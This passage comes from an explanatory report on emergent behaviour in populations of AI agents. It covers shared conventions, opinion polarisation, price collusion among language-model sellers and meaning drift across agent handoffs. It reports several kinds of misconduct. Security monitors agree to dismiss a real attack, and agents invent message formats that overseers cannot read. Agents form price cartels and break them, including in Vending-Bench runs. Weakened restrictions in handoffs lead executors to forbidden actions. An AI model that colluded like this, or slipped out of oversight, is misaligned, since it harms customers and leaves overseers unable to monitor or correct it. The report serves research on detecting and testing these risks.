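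A convention becomes a safety problem when the options are equivalent for the agents but not for the people their work affects. For example, the security monitors described earlier earned rewards for matching each other, so they could settle on dismissing a real attack and still collect rewards while it continued. A format can also be efficient for agents but hard for people to read, which matters if human overseers rely on the messages, as with the conventions OpenAI's agents invented in the July 2026 incident.

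Committed agents can also replace a harmless convention that a group has already adopted with a harmful one. Passaro and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this without hacking any agent or spreading false information. The attacker only has to place committed agents where they will meet many others.

Baronchelli told Quadir that developers should test groups at a range of sizes rather than just one. For the naming game this takes little computation, because developers can simulate a group of any size from 1,365 stored answers, one for each possible memory state. But the number of memory states grows very quickly with the number of options. With ten words instead of two, five remembered rounds give about ten billion states. For agents that write free text, developers would have to run the live groups themselves, and finding a bias that appears only among thousands of agents would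 take a lot of computation.

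## How a population of agents splits into opposed camps

Most of the processes described so far make agents more alike. Agents copy a choice, join a majority or settle on a word, and even a group stuck on an opinion its members do not favour is nearly unanimous about it. If six agents hold opinions between 0 and 1 and each moves to the average of all six, they agree after one round. Opposed camps form and last only if something weakens or reverses the influence between agents that disagree.

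### Ignoring distant views

The simplest addition is a limit on how distant a view can be and still count. In a bounded-confidence model, each agent moves to the average of all the opinions within a distance *ε* of its own, including its own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause analysed this version in 2002. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, the rule is

*x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = average of all *x*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) for which |*x*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)| ≤ *ε*.

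Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. With *ε* = 0.3, the three low agents take account only of one another, and so do the three high ones. They move to 0.1 and 0.9 in one round and stay there. With *ε* = 0.7, the camps merge:

| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.275, 0.4, 0.6, 0.725, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.58 |
| 3 | All at 0.5 |

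The group splits if *ε* is below 0.6, because the two agents nearest the middle, at 0.2 and 0.8, ignore each other. At 0.6 or above, they draw everyone else together. With *ε* back at 0.3, adding a seventh agent at 0.5 also unites the group, because that agent is just close enough to influence both sides. All seven agents reach 0.5 after eight rounds.

A language model has no built-in *ε*, but its prompt can include an instruction to disregard views it dislikes. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared agents with and without such an instruction. Ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent played a character with a job, a political leaning and a starting opinion from −2 to 2, with two agents at each of the five values. At each of 100 steps, one agent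 wrote a short post and another read it and gave its view.

The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' opinions at the end of the simulation. It was 1.49 at the start. The researchers wrote a true and a false version of every claim.

| Instruction to favour one's own beliefs | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

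Without the instruction, the agents' views converged and mostly moved towards the truth, whatever their characters were supposed to believe. Influence between agents explains only part of this, since agents that never talked to one another also drifted towards the truth when asked repeatedly. The strong version of the instruction told agents to "only believe information that supports your beliefs", and it mainly preserved the differences they started with. Even a score of 1.52 is closer to that of the original uniform spread than to the 2.11 that two camps of five at opposite ends of the scale would have produced.

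Another limit of bounded confidence is that averaging can separate agents but can't move any of them outside the range of opinions the group started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families do leave that range, and attributes this to the pull of a hidden position that differs from the agent's stated starting opinion.

### Choosing like-minded contacts

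Agents can also cut themselves off from opposing views by choosing whom they talk to. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, tested this with 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussing US political issues. At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral, 20% leaned moderately to each side, and 10% held strong views on each side.

In each round, an agent wrote a short argument for its current opinion and decided whether to keep talking to its partner. If it declined, the program assigned it a new partner at random. The agent then wrote a message to persuade its partner, and later revised its opinion after reading the messages its contacts had sent.

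The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control, while the other agents formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions were between agents in the same camp, depending on the issue.

The most informative test removed the agents' choice of contacts. When agents always talked to random partners, or only to those they had at the start, one camp grew to about 75% of the population. This fits the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, in which every agent saw all the others and groups usually ended up mostly on one side. Agents also switched contacts less than half as often and polarised less when the model's temperature, which controls how varied its replies are, was low. This too suggests that choosing contacts contributes to polarisation.

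Once the camps had formed, contact with opponents did little to reduce polarisation. When Piao and colleagues let the agents read only messages from moderate opponents for five rounds, polarisation fell by about 2%. Telling agents to be open to persuasion reduced it by 11.8%. The bounded-confidence model offers a possible explanation for the small effect of contact. An agent that disregards distant views won't change its mind when it sees more of them, and few neutral agents may be left to connect the camps.

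A platform can also choose an agent's contacts. In *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 50 GPT-4o-mini agents with assigned personalities and starting beliefs exchanged views for 30 simulated days over a fixed network. The program showed each agent only the neighbours whose beliefs were within 2 points of its own, on a scale from −2 to 2. Large clusters of like-minded agents formed in two kinds of network that resemble human ones, one with tightly knit neighbourhoods and one with a few highly connected hubs, but not in a network with random links.

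The filter alone cannot explain those clusters. With a limit this wide, five agents spread evenly over the scale would agree within two rounds if they were all linked and simply averaged their opinions. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect remained without the filter, so the pattern of links or the agents' own reasoning must have contributed. Their result is hard to reconcile with that of Piao and colleagues, whose agents moved towards one camp when their contacts were fixed. Wang's agents, unlike Piao's, had personalities, which might have made them harder to sway, but neither study tested this.

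*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a later team's repeat of the experiment. In the network with hubs, the variance of beliefs rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584 originally. A change from an even spread over five points to two equal camps at the extremes would raise it by 2, so the beliefs separated only partly. In the network of tightly knit neighbourhoods, the variance also rose, but disagreement between neighbours did not fall as it had in the original experiment.

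Agents can sort themselves into camps without filters. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a simple platform without a recommendation algorithm, where agents could post, repost and follow one another, and partisan clusters still formed. However, the agents' assigned characters included political allegiances, so the experiment shows agents sorting themselves along a division they were given.

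Agents also tend to connect with similar agents outside such experiments. Hashemi and Macy found this pattern in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, which analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social platform for AI agents. These connections make polarisation possible, but they can form without producing opposed camps.

### Distrust and arbitrary labels

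Under the bounded-confidence rule, an opponent's message has at worst no effect. In the simulation by Piao and colleagues, however, contact with opponents made some agents more extreme, though only about 1 or 2% of them. A message can push an agent further from the sender's view if the agent thinks the sender is usually wrong. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which agents learn both what to believe and whom to trust.

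A simplified version of their calculation shows how this works. Let *a* be the probability an agent gives to a statement being true, and *u* the probability it gives to the speaker being unreliable, meaning that the speaker asserts the opposite of the truth. The agent would expect to hear the statement with probability *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*, so after hearing it, the agent's new belief is

*a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*].

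Suppose an agent's belief in a statement, *a*, is 30%. If a specific speaker whom it distrusts by only *u* = 20% makes the statement, the agent's belief rises to 63%, and its trust in the speaker falls from 80% to 63%. If a speaker with *u* = 80% makes the same statement, belief falls to 10% and distrust rises to 90%. Agreement and trust therefore reinforce each other, as do disagreement and distrust. In simulations of 100 such agents with random starting opinions, two camps formed, and chance determined which camp each agent joined.

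Caticha and colleagues then gave every agent one of two meaningless labels, A or B. A biased agent adds an amount *b* to its perceived agreement with a message from its own group and subtracts *b* if the message comes from the other group. For example, if its agreement with a message is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, the score becomes 0.8 when the sender is in its own group and −0.2 when the sender is in the other. A negative score counts as disagreement, so the agent loses trust in the outsider even though it agrees with the message.

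When enough agents had this bias, the camps formed along the labels. But in a set of long runs with 40 agents, half of them strongly biased, agents trusted their own group even though label and opinion were almost uncorrelated (0.03). When all the agents had a weaker bias, the correlation was 0.60.

These agents are defined by equations, and Caticha and colleagues used a language model only to check the rule for a single agent. The language model's opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. They have not yet tested a population of language-model agents.

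There is more evidence for in-group bias itself. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) describes an audit in which many models showed "us versus them" thinking. Caticha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Messi Lee in which agents directed more trust-building actions towards their own group, and other work in which models acting as judges preferred text they had written themselves. If agents can recognise text from their own model, they may be able to form coalitions without assigned labels. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone might join them in certain networks, but they did not test this.

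### How much of the division came from the design

Piao and colleagues say they built no rules for polarisation into their system, but their prompts told agents that people were divided into five standpoints and asked them to argue for their own standpoint and persuade others. Those instructions were not enough on their own to cause a split, since agents under the same procedure all rejected the flat-Earth theory within ten rounds.

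The experiment's design affected the relative size of the two camps more than whether they formed. Two camps formed in the first runs, but the left-leaning one was larger because GPT-3.5 agents assigned right-leaning views sometimes argued for the left or switched sides. The researchers then made agents check whether each change of opinion was plausible and reconsider if it was not. On average, more than 60% of opinion updates failed the check. The camps became roughly equal in size, but the check also makes agents harder to persuade, much as a smaller *ε* would.

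Piao and colleagues' measure of polarisation is a further weakness. They use the average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2, so a population that all held the same extreme view would score 2, as would one divided into two extreme camps. The shares of agents on each side are therefore better evidence of a split. A falling score shows that agents became more moderate, but not that the camps came closer together.

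The pattern did hold with some other models. Piao and colleagues found opposed camps with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama 3, although the Llama 3 agents leaned the opposite way. They left out Claude 3 because it answered only about 10% of the political questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models for sensitivity to wording. It presented the same character descriptions for 100 agents as bullet points in one condition and as prose in the other. The agents' opinions were fixed, so the experiment measured only whether like-minded agents interacted more with one another. Switching the format changed this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The changes with DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.023) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.002) were not statistically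 significant. When an echo chamber is found with only one model and one prompt format, the format may therefore account for part of its strength.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

Many of these studies use agents to learn about human society, which affects how researchers interpret the results. Chuang and colleagues regard their agents' convergence on accurate views as a limitation, because it makes the agents poor substitutes for people who deny climate change. Someone worried about AI agents would find the same result reassuring. Instructing an agent to dismiss opposing evidence is a sensible way to imitate a stubborn person, but researchers can learn little from it about how agents would behave without that instruction.

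A smaller group of studies is concerned with the agents themselves. An early one, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), reports that agents in echo chambers moved towards extreme positions. In *GraphWake*, Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that attacking 10% of the agents in a simulation based on Moltbook records raised the average variance of opinions from 0.098 to 0.146.

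The evidence for polarisation among AI agents is weaker than the evidence for cascades, contagion, conformity or conventions. Experiments on the other patterns often compare agents that can see one another's behaviour with agents that cannot, and find large effects across several models. The polarisation experiments more often start with agents that have been assigned opposing views, and the clearest demonstration that agents' own choices can drive a split relies mainly on GPT-3.5. None of these studies documents agents splitting into lasting camps while doing ordinary work.

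The experiments by Chuang, Piao, Wang, Ye and their colleagues also leave out the populations that may be most likely to split. All the agents in each population ran on the same model and so shared its leanings, which favours agreement. Agents built on rival companies' models could start with different leanings and might trust agents like themselves more.

It is also unclear how much a split would affect agents' work. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), earlier studies of this kind had not measured a group's task performance together with its polarisation. Two camps of coding agents might catch each other's mistakes, or they might keep rewriting the same file.

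## How competing agents come to collude

Buyers lose out when sellers stop competing, which can happen in two ways. In an explicit agreement, sellers tell one another what they will charge or which customers they will leave alone. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without discussing it with the others, because it expects them to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices.

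### A price that rivals also read

Both customers and rivals can see a posted price. An agent that cuts its price soon sees in the market data that its rivals have matched the cut, which discourages it from cutting again. If it writes in its notes that undercutting started a price war, it will read that note the next time it considers a cut.

The same loop can raise prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, set a language-model agent against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the agent posted the same price as the rule. A tie split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rule raised its price and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. This was a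 single run, but it shows that prices can climb together when only one seller is a language model.

### How patient a seller has to be

Economists explain lasting tacit collusion by comparing what a seller gains from cutting its price with what it loses when rivals punish it. Suppose *n* sellers with equal costs offer the same product, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price (the price a single owner of all the businesses would choose), they earn a total profit of *π* each round, or *π*/*n* each. A seller that charges slightly less earns almost all of *π* for one round. The others then sell at cost for ever, so nobody makes a profit again.

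Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. With *δ* = 0.9, a profit of 100 next round counts as 90 today, and a profit of 100 in the round after that counts as 81. Keeping to the high price for ever is worth

(*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

Cheating is worth *π*. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

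Collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups because each seller gets a smaller share of the market by colluding and so gains more by undercutting the others. It is also harder when rivals are slow to notice cheating. If a cheater can keep the whole market for *k* rounds before the others react, the condition for collusion becomes *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Smallest *δ* if rivals react after one round | Smallest *δ* if they react after two |
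|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.94 |

Punishment can be temporary, but it must last longer when there are more sellers. With *n* sellers, a cheater gains (*n* − 1) times its normal share of the profit in one round, then loses one share in each round of punishment. With eight sellers, a seller would need to expect at least seven rounds without profit to be deterred from cheating, even if it valued all rounds equally.

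These conditions determine when collusion can last, but not whether agents will start it. Charging the competitive price in every round is just as stable, as Bichler and colleagues point out. The argument also assumes that no seller knows when the game will end. In a known last round, every seller would cut its price because nobody could be punished later. Since prices would fall in that round anyway, the threat of punishment couldn't prevent price cuts in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A language model also has no fixed *δ*, and an experimenter can change only what the prompt tells it about the future.

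### From trial and error to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how well each one pays in each situation. They learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices. But Q-learning programs need long and costly training, which made it doubtful that real sellers would rely on them.

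Language models don't need that training to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent read the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that its competitor was a computer.

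The products in this market differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is 1.92. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.37 and raises the monopoly price to about 2.00, so sellers have more to gain from colluding.

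Undercutting is also less tempting here than when the cheapest seller takes everything. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round from colluding, *D* its profit in the round when it cheats, and *N* its profit under competition. If rivals return to the competitive price for ever after a cut, collusion can last when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

In this market *C* is 33.8 and *N* is 22.3. If the rival charges the monopoly price, the most profitable reply is a price of about 1.66, which makes *D* about 41.2. The smallest *δ* is then 7.4/18.9, or 0.39, compared with 0.5 for two sellers of identical products.

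Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The second included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and the average price was 1.69. When the researchers reran the market in February 2026 with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79 and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

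They also tested a prompt that told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory a lower *δ* makes collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. The instruction may have been too mild, since the high price becomes unstable only when *δ* falls below 0.39. The agents' notes also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, so mentioning the future may have made the agents more concerned about it.

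### Giving up a market

Competitors can also collude by dividing products or territories between them instead of fixing prices. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with six models. Two agents running on the same model each decided how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as their combined output of it rose. In the main version, one agent could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other agent's costs were the reverse. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and could not communicate.

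In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) was 73% of its competitive level. If the firms had divided the market completely and charged monopoly prices, it would have fallen to 67%.

The cost difference doesn't explain why each firm entirely left the market for the good that costs it more to make. Under competition, each would still make about 27 units of that good at a profit. Firms also divided the goods when the costs were only slightly different, at 49 and 50.

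Each firm earns about 1,444 a round under competition and 1,800 if each keeps to its cheaper good. A firm that re-entered the other market could earn about 200 more for one round, but would lose about 356 in every later round if competition returned. The smallest *δ* that satisfies the condition above is therefore 0.36. Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market they had left, and take this as a sign that the agents understood the risk of retaliation. The agents might also have stayed out through inertia. They saw only the last 15 rounds of data, so after 15 rounds away, they could learn how the other good had sold only from their own notes. Forcing one firm to re-enter and watching the other's response would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

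### Sellers that can send messages

When agents can talk, they often agree on prices explicitly. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each buying at the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

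When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone do not establish it, because sellers with equal costs also charge the same price under perfect competition. The published account doesn't give the price level, the number of runs or the response to a forced price cut, so the evidence for tacit collusion is weaker than for explicit collusion. The account does show that eight agents can agree on a price floor as readily as three, although in theory eight should find it harder to maintain.

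*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found collusion less often. Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could send one another public messages. The seller with the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose or stayed high.

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
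| Also value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Also take on a patient, long-term personality | 3 of 5 |

The last row fits the idea that patience favours collusion, but the second row does not. If three collusive runs were placed at random among the ten in the last two rows, all three would fall in the last row one time in twelve. Huang and colleagues call this tacit collusion, although sellers that can send messages might also reach an explicit agreement.

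The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a clearer case from a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. No prompt mentioned collusion, but models from every major developer repeatedly formed cartels. One seller told another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

### Cartels among vending machines

The safety-testing company Andon Labs runs a longer competition called Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Several agents have fixed prices by emailing one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and remarked, "My pricing coordination worked!" after the price of bottled water rose to $3.

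Andon Labs' own accounts show that this behaviour varies between models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

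According to Anderson, Anthropic traced Claude's cartels and other misconduct in the Arena to training in running businesses and training in resisting hostile agents. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, which suggests that "disappeared" is too strong, but its report does support the view that training greatly affects how readily a model colludes.

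The July 2026 competition shows how fragile such agreements can be. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms. According to Reece (2026), who summarises TechCrunch's report, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

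If customers always chose the cheapest machine, that one cent would raise Sol's expected profit per customer from about 22 cents (a third of the 65-cent margin) to 64 cents. Future punishment has to outweigh this gain to deter undercutting, and the Arena's rules may weaken the punishment. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, the prompt used to test Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents. An agent that must finish ahead of its rivals gains little from a cartel that enriches them all equally, but it gains a lot by undercutting the others while they obey the cartel. The prompt may also make all kinds of ruthless behaviour more common, so the Arena is a poor guide to how often agents with ordinary instructions would form cartels.

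### What sellers can see

The information agents receive can matter as much as the model they run on. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most ordinary learning programs reach competitive prices in such a market. Language-model agents kept prices well above cost when they set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. When they instead read summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell almost to cost.

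To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Changing the form in which agents gave their prices left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. The researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

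The result fits the theory, since a seller that cannot see its rival's prices will be slower to notice a cut and less able to punish it. The share of the agents' notes that discussed the rival also fell, from 96–99% with full histories and visible prices to 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices.

In these experiments, prices sometimes stayed high without the agents matching each other's prices. One agent kept its price high while a second, which could not see that price, learned from its own sales that it did best by charging somewhat less. The first agent then occasionally cut its price for a short time to win back some customers. Both prices could stay above cost without any agreement between the agents. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning.

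### Testing whether anyone would punish a cut

High prices alone are weak evidence that sellers are restraining one another. Two copies of a model that tends to choose round numbers or generous margins would also charge high prices, even if neither responded to the other. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) build a theoretical model in which two sellers use the same language model, with a built-in tendency towards high prices. Prompts can have a similar effect, as Fish and colleagues show with two versions of a prompt.

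Fish and colleagues tested whether agents kept prices high because they expected retaliation. They reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. When the sentence was about avoiding price wars, the agent's next price was on average 0.04 higher than in the original run. When it was about undercutting, the price was 0.04 lower. This suggests that concern about price wars raises prices, although erasing the agent's other notes may have contributed. The experiment doesn't show whether a rival would actually start a price war.

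They also found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less, which they read as consistent with punishment. But a seller that isn't trying to punish its rival will usually lower its price too, since that is the best way to win back customers.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) designed a test that separates the two. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and all future random draws. They force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, then let both markets continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut. A seller maximising only its current profit would match between 29% and 44% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that, and for evidence that the cut is unprofitable.

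Only one of nine prompted language models, GPT-5.2, responded more strongly than that baseline in a way that indicated punishment. It matched forced price cuts in full, but not when it was told that only the current round counted. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Another model, told to care only about current profit, reproduced the statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had read as punishment, so the pattern can appear without punishment.

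A second check multiplies all the money amounts by ten. This should not affect a real pricing strategy, because the relative gains and losses stay the same. But it changed how high prices were relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of the seven set-ups tested with Tran and Yu's own prompt. Those agents were probably influenced by the size of the numbers.

The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in two ways that led to almost identical prices. One version learned against a rival that always copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither agent reacted to a forced 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable. These agents had learned to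 avoid punishment but not to inflict it. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other agent matched the cut in full, and the agent that made it lost money.

Prices and profits from ordinary rounds could not have distinguished these pairs. The second kind of pair appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then price cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable. The rival used in training had not been part of any cartel, so agents can learn to enforce high prices as a by-product of learning to cope with a competitor that cheats.

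The test cuts a price for only one round, so it would miss an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting. It also requires a copy of the live market, which few outsiders can make. Reading the agents' notes cannot replace the test, because several models wrote about price wars or retaliation and then did nothing when a rival cut its price.

The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence for explicit price-fixing among agents that can talk to each other than for tacit collusion backed by punishment. Agents also reach high prices without communicating, but for most of the models tested, habit explains those prices at least as well as such collusion does.

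### Pricing software in real markets

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older kinds of software. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, cited by Fish and colleagues, used price patterns to infer which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both had adopted them but not if only one had. This suggests that the programs' responses to each other mattered, because better forecasting alone should have helped a station whatever its rival used.

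Fish and colleagues also cite two studies. One found that pricing algorithms made tacit collusion easier in online retail. In the other, by Adams and colleagues (2026), firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. The second result is harder to interpret, because a firm might earn a higher markup if its software better predicts what each customer will pay, even if competition is as strong as before.

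These studies make it plausible that automated sellers can weaken competition outside a laboratory, but they do not show how often language-model agents would do so. The petrol stations' software had a narrow task and did not write notes or send messages, whereas a language model can start with general knowledge of price wars and, if it can message its rivals, propose a deal. But real markets have changing costs, new competitors and customers who compare many products, which make a rival's price harder to interpret.

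Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. None of these studies documents tacit collusion between language-model agents in a real market.

### What the law requires

High or parallel prices alone generally do not violate competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a case under it needs evidence of an agreement. Competitors may lawfully watch one another's prices and respond, so courts look for evidence beyond parallel prices, such as communication between the firms, or conduct that would make business sense only if rivals had promised to do the same. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement, but it too allows a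 firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices.

This legal distinction differs from the economic one. If the vending companies had been real, Sol's $2.15 price floor would have looked like an illegal agreement, even though Sol broke it at once. Two agents that never communicated but reliably punished each other's price cuts could harm customers for much longer without making any agreement that a court would recognise. Tran and Yu note that competition law may not cover this kind of collusion.

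Agents that do exchange messages raise a different problem, which is whether their words commit the companies that use them. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that debate about pricing algorithms has paid much attention to shared data and too little to coordination through language. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who told antitrust lawyers in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark concerned whether a company with pricing software it does not understand can claim to take antitrust rules seriously. It doesn't settle when an agent's message counts as its owner's agreement. (A later section covers trials of penalties in simulated markets.)

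A seller may also not know that its agent is colluding, and asking the model may not help. GPT-4 agents had charged high prices in Fish and colleagues' market. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it replied that it would not, and that coordinating prices with competitors is illegal in many places.

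## How meaning drifts as messages pass between agents

Suppose a manager agent asks for a list of customers who have stopped paying. A second agent passes this on as a request for "inactive customers", and a third lists people who have not logged in for a month. Each step looks reasonable, but the final list is not the one the manager asked for.

Three processes can cause this kind of semantic drift. Agents leave out details when they summarise. They also reword messages to resemble what their model tends to write, whatever the original contained. And agents that work together may develop shorthand that outsiders cannot read. The model itself stays the same in all three processes, unlike in model collapse, where developers train new models on older models' output and rare kinds of text gradually disappear.

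### Small losses add up

Suppose each agent has a 97% chance of passing on a constraint it has read, and later agents cannot recover a dropped one. The constraint survives *n* handoffs with probability 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 74% after ten handoffs and 54% after twenty. If a task has ten such constraints and agents drop them independently, the chance that all ten survive twenty handoffs is about 0.2%. A tester checking single handoffs would still see each constraint passed on 97% of the time.

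Even occasional checking changes this result. If an agent that receives a message without the constraint has a 10% chance of looking up the original request and restoring the constraint, the share of chains that have it never falls below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.03), or about 77%, however long the chain.

Real agents lose some kinds of information faster than others. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarise 36 invented workplace conversations for another agent. The conversations contained facts that the next agent needed, such as times and decisions, and limits on what it could reveal, such as "for the coordinator only". A judge model scored each item from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The limits scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and about 0.57 in summaries restricted to 25 words, while the facts stayed close to 1.

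A likely reason is that the next agent cannot do its task without the facts, whereas a limit matters only if someone is about to break it. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Wang with a similar pattern, in which the loss or weakening of policy facts rose from 0% when one agent did all the work to 85% when a coordinating agent delegated it to others.

The wording of a limit also affects whether the next agent obeys it. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a private fact with a vague caution such as "use discretion", the three models revealed it to the wrong audience in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. With an explicit restriction, all three did so in less than 15% of cases. Agents that read the limits without a handoff also leaked private facts, so handoffs are not the only cause of such leaks.

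### Restrictions that remain but stop restricting

A restriction can also stay in the message but lose its force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with office tasks that an agent must not complete yet, such as sending a document that still needs security approval. A reviewer agent correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor agent, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one case, the model mentioned the missing approval in the handoff but called it a formality, and the executor tried to send the document.

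The table shows some of the results from 1,296 episodes with six model set-ups.

| How the model wrote the handoff | Restriction weakened or missing | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the restriction in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the text but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
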